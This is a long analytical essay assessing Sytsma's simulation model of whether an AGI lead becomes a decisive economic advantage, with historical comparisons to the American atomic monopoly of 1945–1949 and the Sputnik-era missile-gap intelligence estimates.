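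Sytsma's ranges put this loop close to its tipping point. With λx at −0.15, halfway between zero and its lower limit, and the other coefficients at the middle of their ranges, the two sides come to about 0.026 and 0.028, so the lead changes little for decades. If chips were unlimited, the flywheel would easily prevail at the same settings, with 0.25 on the left and about 0.03 on the right. In this model, scarce hardware does much to keep a lead from growing ever larger when the technology itself spreads.

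### 4,000 runs

For each run, a computer picks a value for each uncertain coefficient at random from a range, with all values in the range equally likely. Sytsma based the range for λz on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He found no precedent for β or ρ, so he let both vary from 0 to 1.

He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and simulated each with fast and slow capital. With fast capital, investors respond at once to higher productivity, and the full technology and deployment gaps show up in income. With slow capital, only 70 percent of each gap shows up immediately, and the rest follows as the leader builds factories and machines. The counts imply 500 runs for each of the eight combinations, and each run covers 20 years.

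He uses a 100-fold income gap by year 20 as his benchmark for an extreme outcome. To reach that gap from parity, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. With that gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

| Head start | Fast capital: lead fades | Fast capital: 100-fold gap | Slow capital: lead fades | Slow capital: 100-fold gap |
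|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs whatever the head start, because the coefficients determine whether a gap grows or shrinks in the long run. The size of the initial gap affects only how soon it gets large. The small differences in the share of fading leads are mostly due to chance in the random draws.

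In the remaining runs, the lead widens but hasn't reached 100-fold by year 20. These make up about a third of runs with fast capital and a three-month head start, and in them the leader ends up on average about 30 percent richer than the follower. They all count as decisive economic advantages under Sytsma's mathematical test, but a 30 percent lead after two decades doesn't put the leader out of reach, so the 100-fold runs are the ones relevant to fears of a runaway lead.

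A head start of 24 months means that the leader gets extra growth in technology, deployment and hardware for 24 months, not that the follower is 24 months behind. The model doesn't explain this extra growth, which fades afterward, and it also draws the size of the boost at random. With an average boost, fast capital, and no feedback or diffusion, the leader would be about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after three months and more than seven times as rich after 24. Some of the rise from 45.8 to 62.0 percent therefore comes from starting the leader much closer to the finish. None of these figures shows the effect of being two years ahead in calendar time.

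An intelligence explosion occurs in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap. Hardware moats account for 80 of the others and the pure flywheel for two. Even the runs with an explosion take about ten years on average to reach that gap. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that the fastest take about three years and that the median run without one takes about 14.5 years.

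The model therefore gives limited support to the fear that a rival could win before anyone understands what is happening. A head start of months can lead to economic dominance, but dominance usually takes years. Sytsma also measures the head start from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can already do any work a person can, so a lead in today's chatbots wouldn't count.

### What the percentages depend on

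Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, he assumes in that share of draws that the leader's technological advantage reinforces itself. Every run with a positive λx diverges in this model, so the finding that about 80 percent of leads widen results mostly from the range he chose for λx.

His essay says that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", because between 40 and 60 percent of runs reach the 100-fold gap. But nearly all of those runs have a positive λx, and his full study describes the upper end of the λx range as having no historical precedent. The shares measure how much of his chosen parameter space leads to dominance. They would be probabilities only if the ranges reflected how likely each value is, which he doesn't claim.

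The counts allow a rough adjustment. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached the 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative λx, 82 did, which is between 5 and 6 percent. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a technological lead in AI will reinforce itself should replace Sytsma's overall 51 percent with about 24 percent. At one in ten the answer is about 13 percent. (This pools all the head starts and keeps his other ranges, including the speculative ones for β and ρ.)

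In the same counts, more than half of all leads fade when λx is negative, and most of the others widen very slowly. His headline figures obscure this result. So the model largely supports the people who expect diffusion to erode an AI lead, provided they are right that the technology gap tends to close.

The upper limit of 0.5 also has problems. Sytsma derives it from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which argues that automating AI research could greatly speed up software progress. He takes the paper's estimate that AI software now doubles in effectiveness about every six months and supposes that automation makes progress four times as fast for the leader alone. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying and spillovers. The result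 is 0.53, which he rounds down.

That quarter is an assumption about how much of the acceleration is private, which Kokotajlo thought would decide the matter. There is also a mismatch in the calculation, which gives a steady speed at which the leader pulls away, about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, whereas λx is a rate at which the gap compounds. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that level, Sytsma's leader pulls away more slowly than his calculation implies, and above it more quickly. The error doesn't bias all the results in one direction, but it makes the size of the initial lead more important. At a steady 0.5 a year, a leader would reach a 100-fold advantage in technology in about nine years even from a tiny lead.

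Because Sytsma's model combines self-reinforcement and diffusion in a single number, λx, it also can't show which of the two has changed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how states might verify limits on AI, treats them separately. In its model, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month by learning from the leader. This makes it possible to test what happens if research speeds up but the flow of ideas doesn't, or the reverse.

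*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a scenario that doesn't fit Sytsma's scheme. No bloc can sustain an acceleration alone, but transfers between the leading blocs push the combined system over the threshold. Because this acceleration would depend on diffusion, AI progress worldwide could become self-reinforcing without any one bloc's lead doing so. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would then not show that λx is positive.

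### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two ways the follower might respond once the leader is five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows its research and limits how fast it can turn income into hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through measures such as technical standards and government purchasing rules.

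The strongest version of denial prevents a 100-fold gap in 92.8 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5 percent of runs with one. In the explosion runs where it fails, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Containment is much weaker, preventing the gap in 19.3 percent of runs without an explosion and 0.8 percent of runs with one.

Denial fails against explosions largely because of how Sytsma defined the policy. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24, and the lead keeps compounding. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would presumably do far better, though he gives no reason to think any government could manage it. The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

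It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such measures. Full-stack denial resembles the American controls on chip exports, except that the weaker side has to impose it on the stronger one. The weaker side would need to control something the leader can't easily replace, such as a critical factory or mineral, and the model doesn't address whether it does.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. His results give this some support for intelligence explosions, where strong denial works about 25 percent of the time if it begins early enough. For the other runs, they suggest that strength matters more. When denial begins at a five-fold gap, strong denial succeeds 93 percent of the time and weak denial 30 percent, and he notes that strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points.

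His follower also acts as soon as the income gap reaches the trigger, with no delay. If the gap compounds at a λx of 0.3, going from five-fold to 100-fold takes about three and a half years, and at 0.5 it takes a little over two. A government that needed 18 months to respond would use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that time. The ten-year average therefore overstates how long the follower has to respond, because much of the decade passes before the gap is large enough to trigger a response.

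### What the model leaves out

Sytsma acknowledges most of the model's omissions. The model has only two blocs, so the follower can't pool its resources with allies or buy AI from a third country. It also omits trade between the two sides, though a leader that sells AI services to its rival makes the rival richer too.

The model also leaves out military power. A huge income gap doesn't necessarily let the richer side dictate terms. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Sytsma's follower can respond only by changing the economic race, and can't threaten retaliation or find a cheap way to counter whatever the leader builds. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United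 States to prepare for such responses. They recommend making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. They also think that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because that expectation drives the race.

The leader might also gain a usable weapon long before it was 100 times as rich, so the follower might not be safe for the full ten years it would take the leader to reach economic dominance.

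Sytsma also assumes that AGI works reliably and does what its operators want. A leader that couldn't trust its systems would have to deploy them more slowly, or might deploy them anyway and suffer the consequences. Either could end the lead for reasons unrelated to diffusion.

The flywheel is weaker if AI cannot perfectly replace human labour. When some work still needs people, each additional unit of AI labour adds less to output, so a deployment gap produces a smaller income gap. Sytsma's algebra for this case shows that the weakening depends on how much AI each side already uses. It is strongest early on, when people still do much of the work, and disappears as AI takes over. He concludes that imperfect substitution would change the timing of a decisive advantage without ruling one out. That seems correct as algebra, but if the delay is long enough, diffusion could narrow the lead before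 it becomes decisive.

Finally, the coefficients never change during a run, so copying never gets easier as the gap widens, and AI research never reaches a limit. Sytsma notes that if the follower's efforts to catch up grew with the gap, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a limit to how good software can get. If the leader hit such a limit first, it would stop improving while the follower could keep closing the gap.

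### Watching feedbacks instead of milestones

Sytsma advises monitoring the strength of the feedbacks rather than who reaches which capability first. The follower's government would need to estimate the coefficients for the real world, and some are much easier to observe than others.

The link from income to hardware, μ, is the easiest to estimate, because companies report their spending and data centres are visible in satellite images. The link from technology to deployment, ρ, is harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the existing figures support opposite conclusions. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but AI has had no visible effect on the productivity of whole economies. Firms could be slow to absorb AI, or they could be in the early part of a "J-curve", in which they spend years reorganising before a new technology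 pays off. To estimate β, an analyst would have to know how much a company's models improve because customers use them, which only the company can test properly.

The most important coefficient, λx, is also the hardest to observe. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish a breakdown of their research budgets, the growth rate of their internal algorithmic efficiency, and the share of their technical advances that AI produces. From these figures, an analyst could tell only whether AI was speeding up the leader's research. To estimate λx, the analyst would also need to know how much of the gain reaches the follower.

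Some companies do publish partial data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spends on AI per day. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The rise is notable, but it measures spending, and researchers might be getting four times as much done or only slightly more.

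Better data would be of limited help, because the two kinds of lead look alike at first. If a leader's technology is 10 percent better than its rival's, the advantage a year later is about 14 percent when λx is 0.3 and about 9 percent when λx is −0.15. No current measure of AI capability could distinguish those two cases with much confidence, especially when the leader keeps its best models private. By the time the difference is obvious, the follower has missed the early period when, according to Sytsma, a response to an explosion is most likely to succeed.

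A government that took his advice would therefore have to prepare its responses before it knew which kind of lead it faced. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which draws on 26 crisis games played between April 2025 and May 2026, makes two recommendations that would help. Governments should be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems themselves instead of relying on what the companies report, and they should authorise emergency measures in advance, to take effect when an indicator crosses a set threshold. In those games, the emergency measures were fiscal responses to mass unemployment. Authorising measures against a foreign rival in advance is riskier, since a false alarm could set off sanctions or worse against a country whose lead would have faded anyway.

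## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. For a little over four years, the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city and its main rival did not. People who think a technological lead can be decisive often cite this case because it is hard to think of a larger gap between two rivals in such an important weapon. Skeptics also cite it, because during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

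### Bombs, bombers and bases

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the lower count and the yields. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the higher count. The counts may differ partly because they were made at different points in the year. In both series, more than half of the 1949 stockpile was less than a year old.

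In August 1945, officers of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, expected to produce about three bombs a month, which would have given the United States more than 80 by the end of 1947. But the project was breaking up, and its head, General Leslie Groves, was struggling to save the parts that made uranium and plutonium, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). For a time, technical problems threatened to partly close the plutonium works at Hanford. When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the armed forces didn't have enough trained teams to assemble even the few they had.

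Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his complaint that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, some senior officers and a few others could answer. The people publicly debating how to use the American lead therefore didn't know how big it was.

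The bombs also needed aircraft, and in 1947 Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bombing arm, had 22 B-29s that could carry them. According to Battle's account of its early years, the command was at half strength in manpower and had no access to the weapons, which the Atomic Energy Commission guarded. A B-29 could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so an attack had to start from somewhere closer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes an early plan called Pincher, which relied on forward air bases that the United States didn't yet have, with Britain as the main one. The planners also knew too little about Soviet targets to plan in much detail. Convair's B-36 bomber had intercontinental range, but Strategic Air Command did not fully deploy it until 1951.

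According to the official Air Force history, *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995), the decision to build a strong atomic striking force came only at the end of 1947, when the American monopoly was more than half over. Tight budgets then slowed the work until the Korean War brought more money.

### The Harmon report

In May 1949, a committee of six officers, two from each service, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic offensive against the Soviet Union would achieve. The Air Force general Hubert Harmon chaired the committee. The plan at the time, Trojan, was to hit 70 urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the top-secret study by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war and that every bomb would reach its target. Another group was studying whether the bombers could reach the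 targets.

On those assumptions, the committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the target cities. The oil industry would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short.

The officers did not expect the Soviet Union to give up. They thought the bombing would convince most of the population that Soviet propaganda was true and strengthen their will to fight. They also expected that the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired" at first, and would decline only as fuel and equipment ran low. So the United States could have devastated Soviet cities and still lost its allies in continental Europe within the same few months.

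The prediction about morale was the least certain part. The Joint Chiefs generally agreed with the conclusions, but noted that nobody could firmly evaluate such reactions and that selected industries would suffer far more than industry overall. The prediction is still plausible, because the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany, ten times the deaths the committee expected from an atomic attack, and had gone on to take Berlin.

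One reason for caution about the report is that the Navy and the Air Force were then arguing over whether to spend money on aircraft carriers or bombers, and the Navy had an interest in showing that bombing wouldn't win a war. But Air Force officers signed it too, and its assumption that every bomb would reach its target favored the case for bombers. Harmon and colleagues called the atomic bomb the only means of rapidly inflicting serious damage on Soviet war industry, and saw great advantages in using it early. They thought it would help armies and navies win a long war.

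### Twenty years or four

American officials disagreed over how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who had overseen wartime research, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that any country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. At a meeting of senior advisers the following May, General Leslie Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

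Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry, but he also had an argument based on the supply of uranium. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. But low-grade ore was too common for anyone to control, and a government that didn't care about cost could use it.

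The young Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made the same mistake about ore, and many of its nuclear analysts had come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the analysts' forecasts. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. This forecast was more precise but less accurate, and they circulated the 1953 date again on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the episode, found that they repeated the date in another paper on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

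The analysts had evidence that should have changed their estimates. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make perhaps 60 tons of uranium. The analysts calculated that this implied two large plutonium reactors. They then concluded from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union couldn't have the ore to feed them, when it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

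Analysts also used the American project as a template, assumed the Soviets would be no faster, and looked for the wrong kind of reactor. A State Department memorandum accompanying the joint estimate of 1 July 1949 reported firm evidence of a programme to make heavy water, which one type of reactor needs, but "not even low grade rumors" of the pure graphite that another type needs, though it did not rule graphite out. The Soviet reactor that made the plutonium for the first bomb used graphite and had by then been running for a year.

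After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from the earliest possible date. Counted from the most probable date, which is the one planners would normally use, the error was almost four years. One senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". (British intelligence had done better with a forecast of January 1951, though it too relied mainly on the shortage of uranium.)

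The Americans found out about the Soviet test quickly. The Air Force had begun routine flights with filters to catch radioactive dust only in the spring of 1949, and one of these aircraft picked up traces of the test on 3 September. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviet government had said nothing, and Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned it. It had wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own programme.

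### What the Soviets took and what they had to build

Several scientists and technicians inside the Manhattan Project passed its secrets to Moscow. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team and in 1945 handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet device exploded with a force of about 22 kilotons and may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Lyncean Group. As soon as it went off, Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, telephoned an observer who had attended American tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" (Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* tells the story.)

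Burr cites an estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Ord cites the head of the Soviet programme as saying that uranium captured in Germany saved about a year on the first plutonium reactor. These savings may overlap. Without spies, the monopoly would perhaps have lasted five or six years instead of four, still far short of Groves's estimate of twenty. Even if the CIA's analysts had known about the spying and moved their mid-1953 forecast two years earlier, it would still have been almost two years too late.

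Everyone now knew that a bomb could be built, which mattered at least as much. In 1940 this was a guess, and governments hesitate to spend a fortune on one. Ord counts political commitment among the prerequisites for a bomb, and the American programme had little of it in the first years after Einstein's letter. The chairman of the committee in charge even filed away a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet programme in 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. After Hiroshima, no one had to persuade Stalin. He put Beria in charge within two weeks and gave the project whatever it needed.

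The Americans had also spent money finding out which methods worked. They were unsure which kind of bomb would succeed, so they built both. The uranium program cost about three times as much as the plutonium program and produced fewer weapons. A follower who knew this could start with plutonium. At the hearing that Burr describes, a few months before British police arrested Fuchs, another senator wondered why the Soviets should "stumble on to the very best way" without help from somewhere.

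Even with American plans to copy, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium. It had to find and mine poor ore, turn it into pure metal, build reactors and chemical plants, and train people to run them, in a country that the Germans had wrecked. This took four years from Stalin's decision to the first test. The Americans, with no plans to copy, had taken about three and a half years from their full commitment in early 1942. Most of the Soviet response time therefore went into putting those plans into practice, and better American security would have lengthened it only somewhat.

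### Stalin's conduct without a bomb

Stalin also acted as if the bomb didn't matter much. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. His government rejected an American plan for international control that would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were working. In November 1947 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, claimed that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. Meanwhile, a large Soviet army stayed in the middle of Germany, where it could threaten Western Europe even if the United States bombed Soviet cities.

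He may also have known more about the American arsenal than Senator McMahon did. Fuchs had passed figures on American uranium and plutonium production to his Soviet contact, and a physicist could use them to estimate how many bombs there might be.

The boldest Soviet move of the period was the Berlin blockade, which began in June 1948, when the United States had about 50 atomic bombs. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, none of them modified to carry atomic weapons. Stalin kept the blockade up for almost a year. But he was also careful: his forces never shot down the aircraft supplying the city, and in 1946 he had pulled his troops out of northern Iran under pressure. It is hard to tell how much of this caution was due to the bomb and how much to exhaustion after the war or the size of the American economy.

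The best evidence that the monopoly restrained Stalin is that in early 1950, after it ended, he approved Kim Il-Sung's plan to invade South Korea, which he had previously refused to do. Burr argues that the Soviet bomb had emboldened him. But in the same months the Communists had won the civil war in China and American troops had left Korea, so the bomb was probably one of several reasons.

### The argument for preventive war

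Some Americans and Europeans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The best known is John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb and became a consultant to RAND in 1948. He thought that the Soviet Union would certainly get the bomb, that war would then be inevitable, and that it was better to strike first. His obituary in *Life* magazine quotes him as saying that if someone proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that wasn't a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and hoped the threat would be enough.

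The argument for attacking first compares expected deaths. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a war now would kill 20 million people and a later war, with both sides fully armed, would kill 200 million. Attacking now would then kill fewer people in expectation if the chance of the later war were above 10 percent. Von Neumann thought the later war was almost certain, so the conclusion was easy for him. Even someone who thought the Cold War would probably stay peaceful could have reached the same conclusion. No such war happened, but that doesn't settle whether von Neumann was wrong about the risk, because the world may have been lucky.

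The calculation works only if the first war prevents the second. The Harmon committee's findings cast doubt on this. If the bombing didn't make the Soviet Union surrender, the United States would have had to conquer and occupy it, or bomb it again every few years as it rebuilt its laboratories. Otherwise the attack would only have delayed the second war, while killing millions of people and giving the Soviet Union a strong reason for revenge.

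Wrecking the Soviet bomb project alone, much as some strategists now propose to sabotage a rival's AI project, would have taken fewer resources, but it required better information than the Americans had. Although they had known since 1946 about a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, in July 1949 they still weren't sure what kind of reactor to look for.

Russell's threat had a different weakness. It could work only if Stalin believed it, and he had reason to think the American arsenal was small and the United States wouldn't start another world war. If he had refused an ultimatum, Truman would have had to choose between war and a humiliating retreat.

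Truman never seriously considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and they had been sending the Soviets supplies as recently as 1945. The allies in Western Europe would have borne the Soviet retaliation. NSC 68, the policy paper that followed the Soviet test, considered preventive war in April 1950 and rejected it. It said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable, but it also estimated that an attack would not make the Kremlin capitulate and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. Since the moral and military objections both weighed against war, it is difficult to say which was decisive. When the Secretary of the Navy publicly suggested a war to compel peace that August, the administration disowned the speech.

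The CIA's bad forecast may also have contributed. An official who believed the monopoly would probably last until 1953 could put off thinking about what to do with it. Bush and Conant, whose forecast was the most accurate, wanted an international arrangement because they expected the lead to be short and thought a secret arms race would leave everyone worse off. They did not conclude that the country should hurry to exploit its lead.

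### Did the United States have a decisive advantage?

One view is that the United States could have used its atomic monopoly to dominate the world but chose not to. On this view, its small stockpile reflects restraint more than weakness. The country had about half of the world's industrial output and had just built 300,000 aircraft in five years. According to Department of Energy figures, it expanded its stockpile from 13 bombs in 1947 to 170 in 1949 once it wanted to move faster. Had Truman wanted to rule the world, he would have kept the wartime programme going, put bombers in Britain and Turkey, and had several times as many bombs by 1948. Until 1949 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons with which to retaliate, and it had no good way to reach American cities with other weapons.

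The opposing view is that the advantage was never decisive, because the United States couldn't have won a war with the forces and bombs it had. The evidence is the 22 bombers of 1947, the lack of bases, the poor maps and the Harmon committee's conclusions. Stalin's conduct also fits this view, since he probably wouldn't have blockaded Berlin if he had thought himself at the mercy of the United States.

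For the years up to 1948, the second view seems clearly right about what the United States could have done at short notice. The first view would have required the government to start preparing in 1945, against a country that was still formally an ally, and to keep voters in favour of doing so for years. The Soviet Union could have responded in the meantime by dispersing its plants, improving its air defences or moving west before the bombs were ready. The United States might have built a decisive advantage if it had been a rather different country, but it did not have one in the ordinary sense. Even if Trojan had fully succeeded, it would not have met Bostrom's higher standard of complete world domination.

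The years after the monopoly ended in 1949 are harder to judge, because the American lead in usable weapons kept growing. The United States had 438 bombs in 1951 and 1,169 in 1953. The Soviet Union had only a handful that it could deliver by the end of 1951, according to Burr, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. If the United States could ever have destroyed the Soviet Union as a great power while suffering only losses that a ruthless government might have accepted, it was probably in those years. During the same period, American troops fought to a stalemate in Korea against China, which had no atomic weapons, and Truman did not use the bomb.

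## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–1961

The United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1957, when the Soviets took the lead in rockets. On 26 August their news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Many American officials came to expect the Soviet Union to have far more ICBMs than the United States soon, and this expected shortfall was called the "missile gap". In mid-1961, when American analysts had thought the danger would be greatest, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

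### What Sputnik proved

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach orbit, and such a rocket can also carry a heavy warhead across the world. The Soviet lead was real but short. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later, and its Atlas missile flew its full range in November 1958, about 15 months after the Soviet missile did.

The Soviet lead in lifting power lasted longer. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, and the first American satellite weighed 14. The Soviet rocket was bigger partly because its designers had planned for a very heavy warhead, while American designers expected lighter ones and could use smaller missiles. Its size helped it launch satellites but made it a poor weapon. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, put its weight at about 500,000 pounds and note that it needed enormous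 support facilities. Crews also couldn't leave it fueled and ready, because the supercold propellant wouldn't keep.

A satellite launch also couldn't answer outsiders' main military questions: whether a warhead would survive its fall through the atmosphere, how close to a target it would land, and how many missiles the Soviet Union had set up away from the test range, with launchers and trained crews.

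American planners had to guess. In November 1957 President Eisenhower received the Gaither report, a secret study by a committee that had started out looking at fallout shelters. The report warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs while American bombers were almost completely vulnerable on their bases, and it recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Eisenhower doubted that the threat was so serious and rejected most of the advice, but the gist of the report reached the newspapers within weeks.

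### The estimates

The government's official forecasts were national intelligence estimates, which the CIA prepared with the intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed forces. In the December 1957 estimate, analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file built around an internal review, calls this the greatest overestimate of the period.

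Later forecasts counted launchers, a better measure because a missile can't be fired without one. The table gives four successive estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have, or did have, in about mid-1961. The February 1960 figures are in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. A memorandum to a senior CIA official, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), repeats the August 1960 figures. Parkinson and Potter give the June 1961 figures, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives those of September 1961.

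| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

Parkinson and Potter give the actual number of launchers as four, so the joint figure of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for a date less than 18 months away. The Air Force's forecasts for later years were higher still. It predicted 640 launchers in mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

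The Air Force also had the most to gain, since a large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview the CIA published with its declassified documents, calls it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to benefit. But self-interest explains only part of the error. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, also overestimated the Soviet force more than tenfold in August 1960. The CIA, which had no missile program to fund, overestimated it too.

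### From factories to launchers

The analysts had good information about Soviet missile tests but, because of Soviet secrecy, almost none about deployment. They could track flights from the test site and knew the rocket worked. They assumed that continued testing meant the Soviet Union planned to deploy the missile widely, and estimated how quickly it could do so. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the February 1960 range was based on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two.

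They also calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They didn't think it was trying to get that many so soon, because this would take a crash programme and would still leave the Americans able to retaliate. The Air Force disagreed and thought that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority. Neither side had found any of the missiles, and both were reasoning about how many a sensible Soviet planner would build.

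Such reasoning couldn't reveal what the Soviet leaders had decided. Around 1958 they chose to deploy only a few of the clumsy first missiles and wait for a smaller successor with storable fuel. Their factories could have produced many more, so a forecast based on even a perfect estimate of factory capacity would have been too high.

There were hints that the Soviet missile programme was moving more slowly than expected. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since the previous November, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel stopped believing that the Soviets were running a crash programme, but still expected them to have up to 400 or 500 missiles, perhaps by late 1962. In early 1960 analysts from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. They could confirm only the test range, and rated just four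 others as possible.

The CIA's Roland Inlow, who ran much of this work, also asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles. He concluded that a force of 500 would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. It was hard to see how the Soviets could hide an effort on that scale.

Most analysts decided they had seen too little of the Soviet Union to infer a small force from the lack of evidence. In the August 1960 estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they still couldn't positively identify an operational site or any training of ICBM troops, so they relied on indirect evidence such as Soviet strategic ideas and production habits. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates.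 He was right, though his own forecast was also too high.

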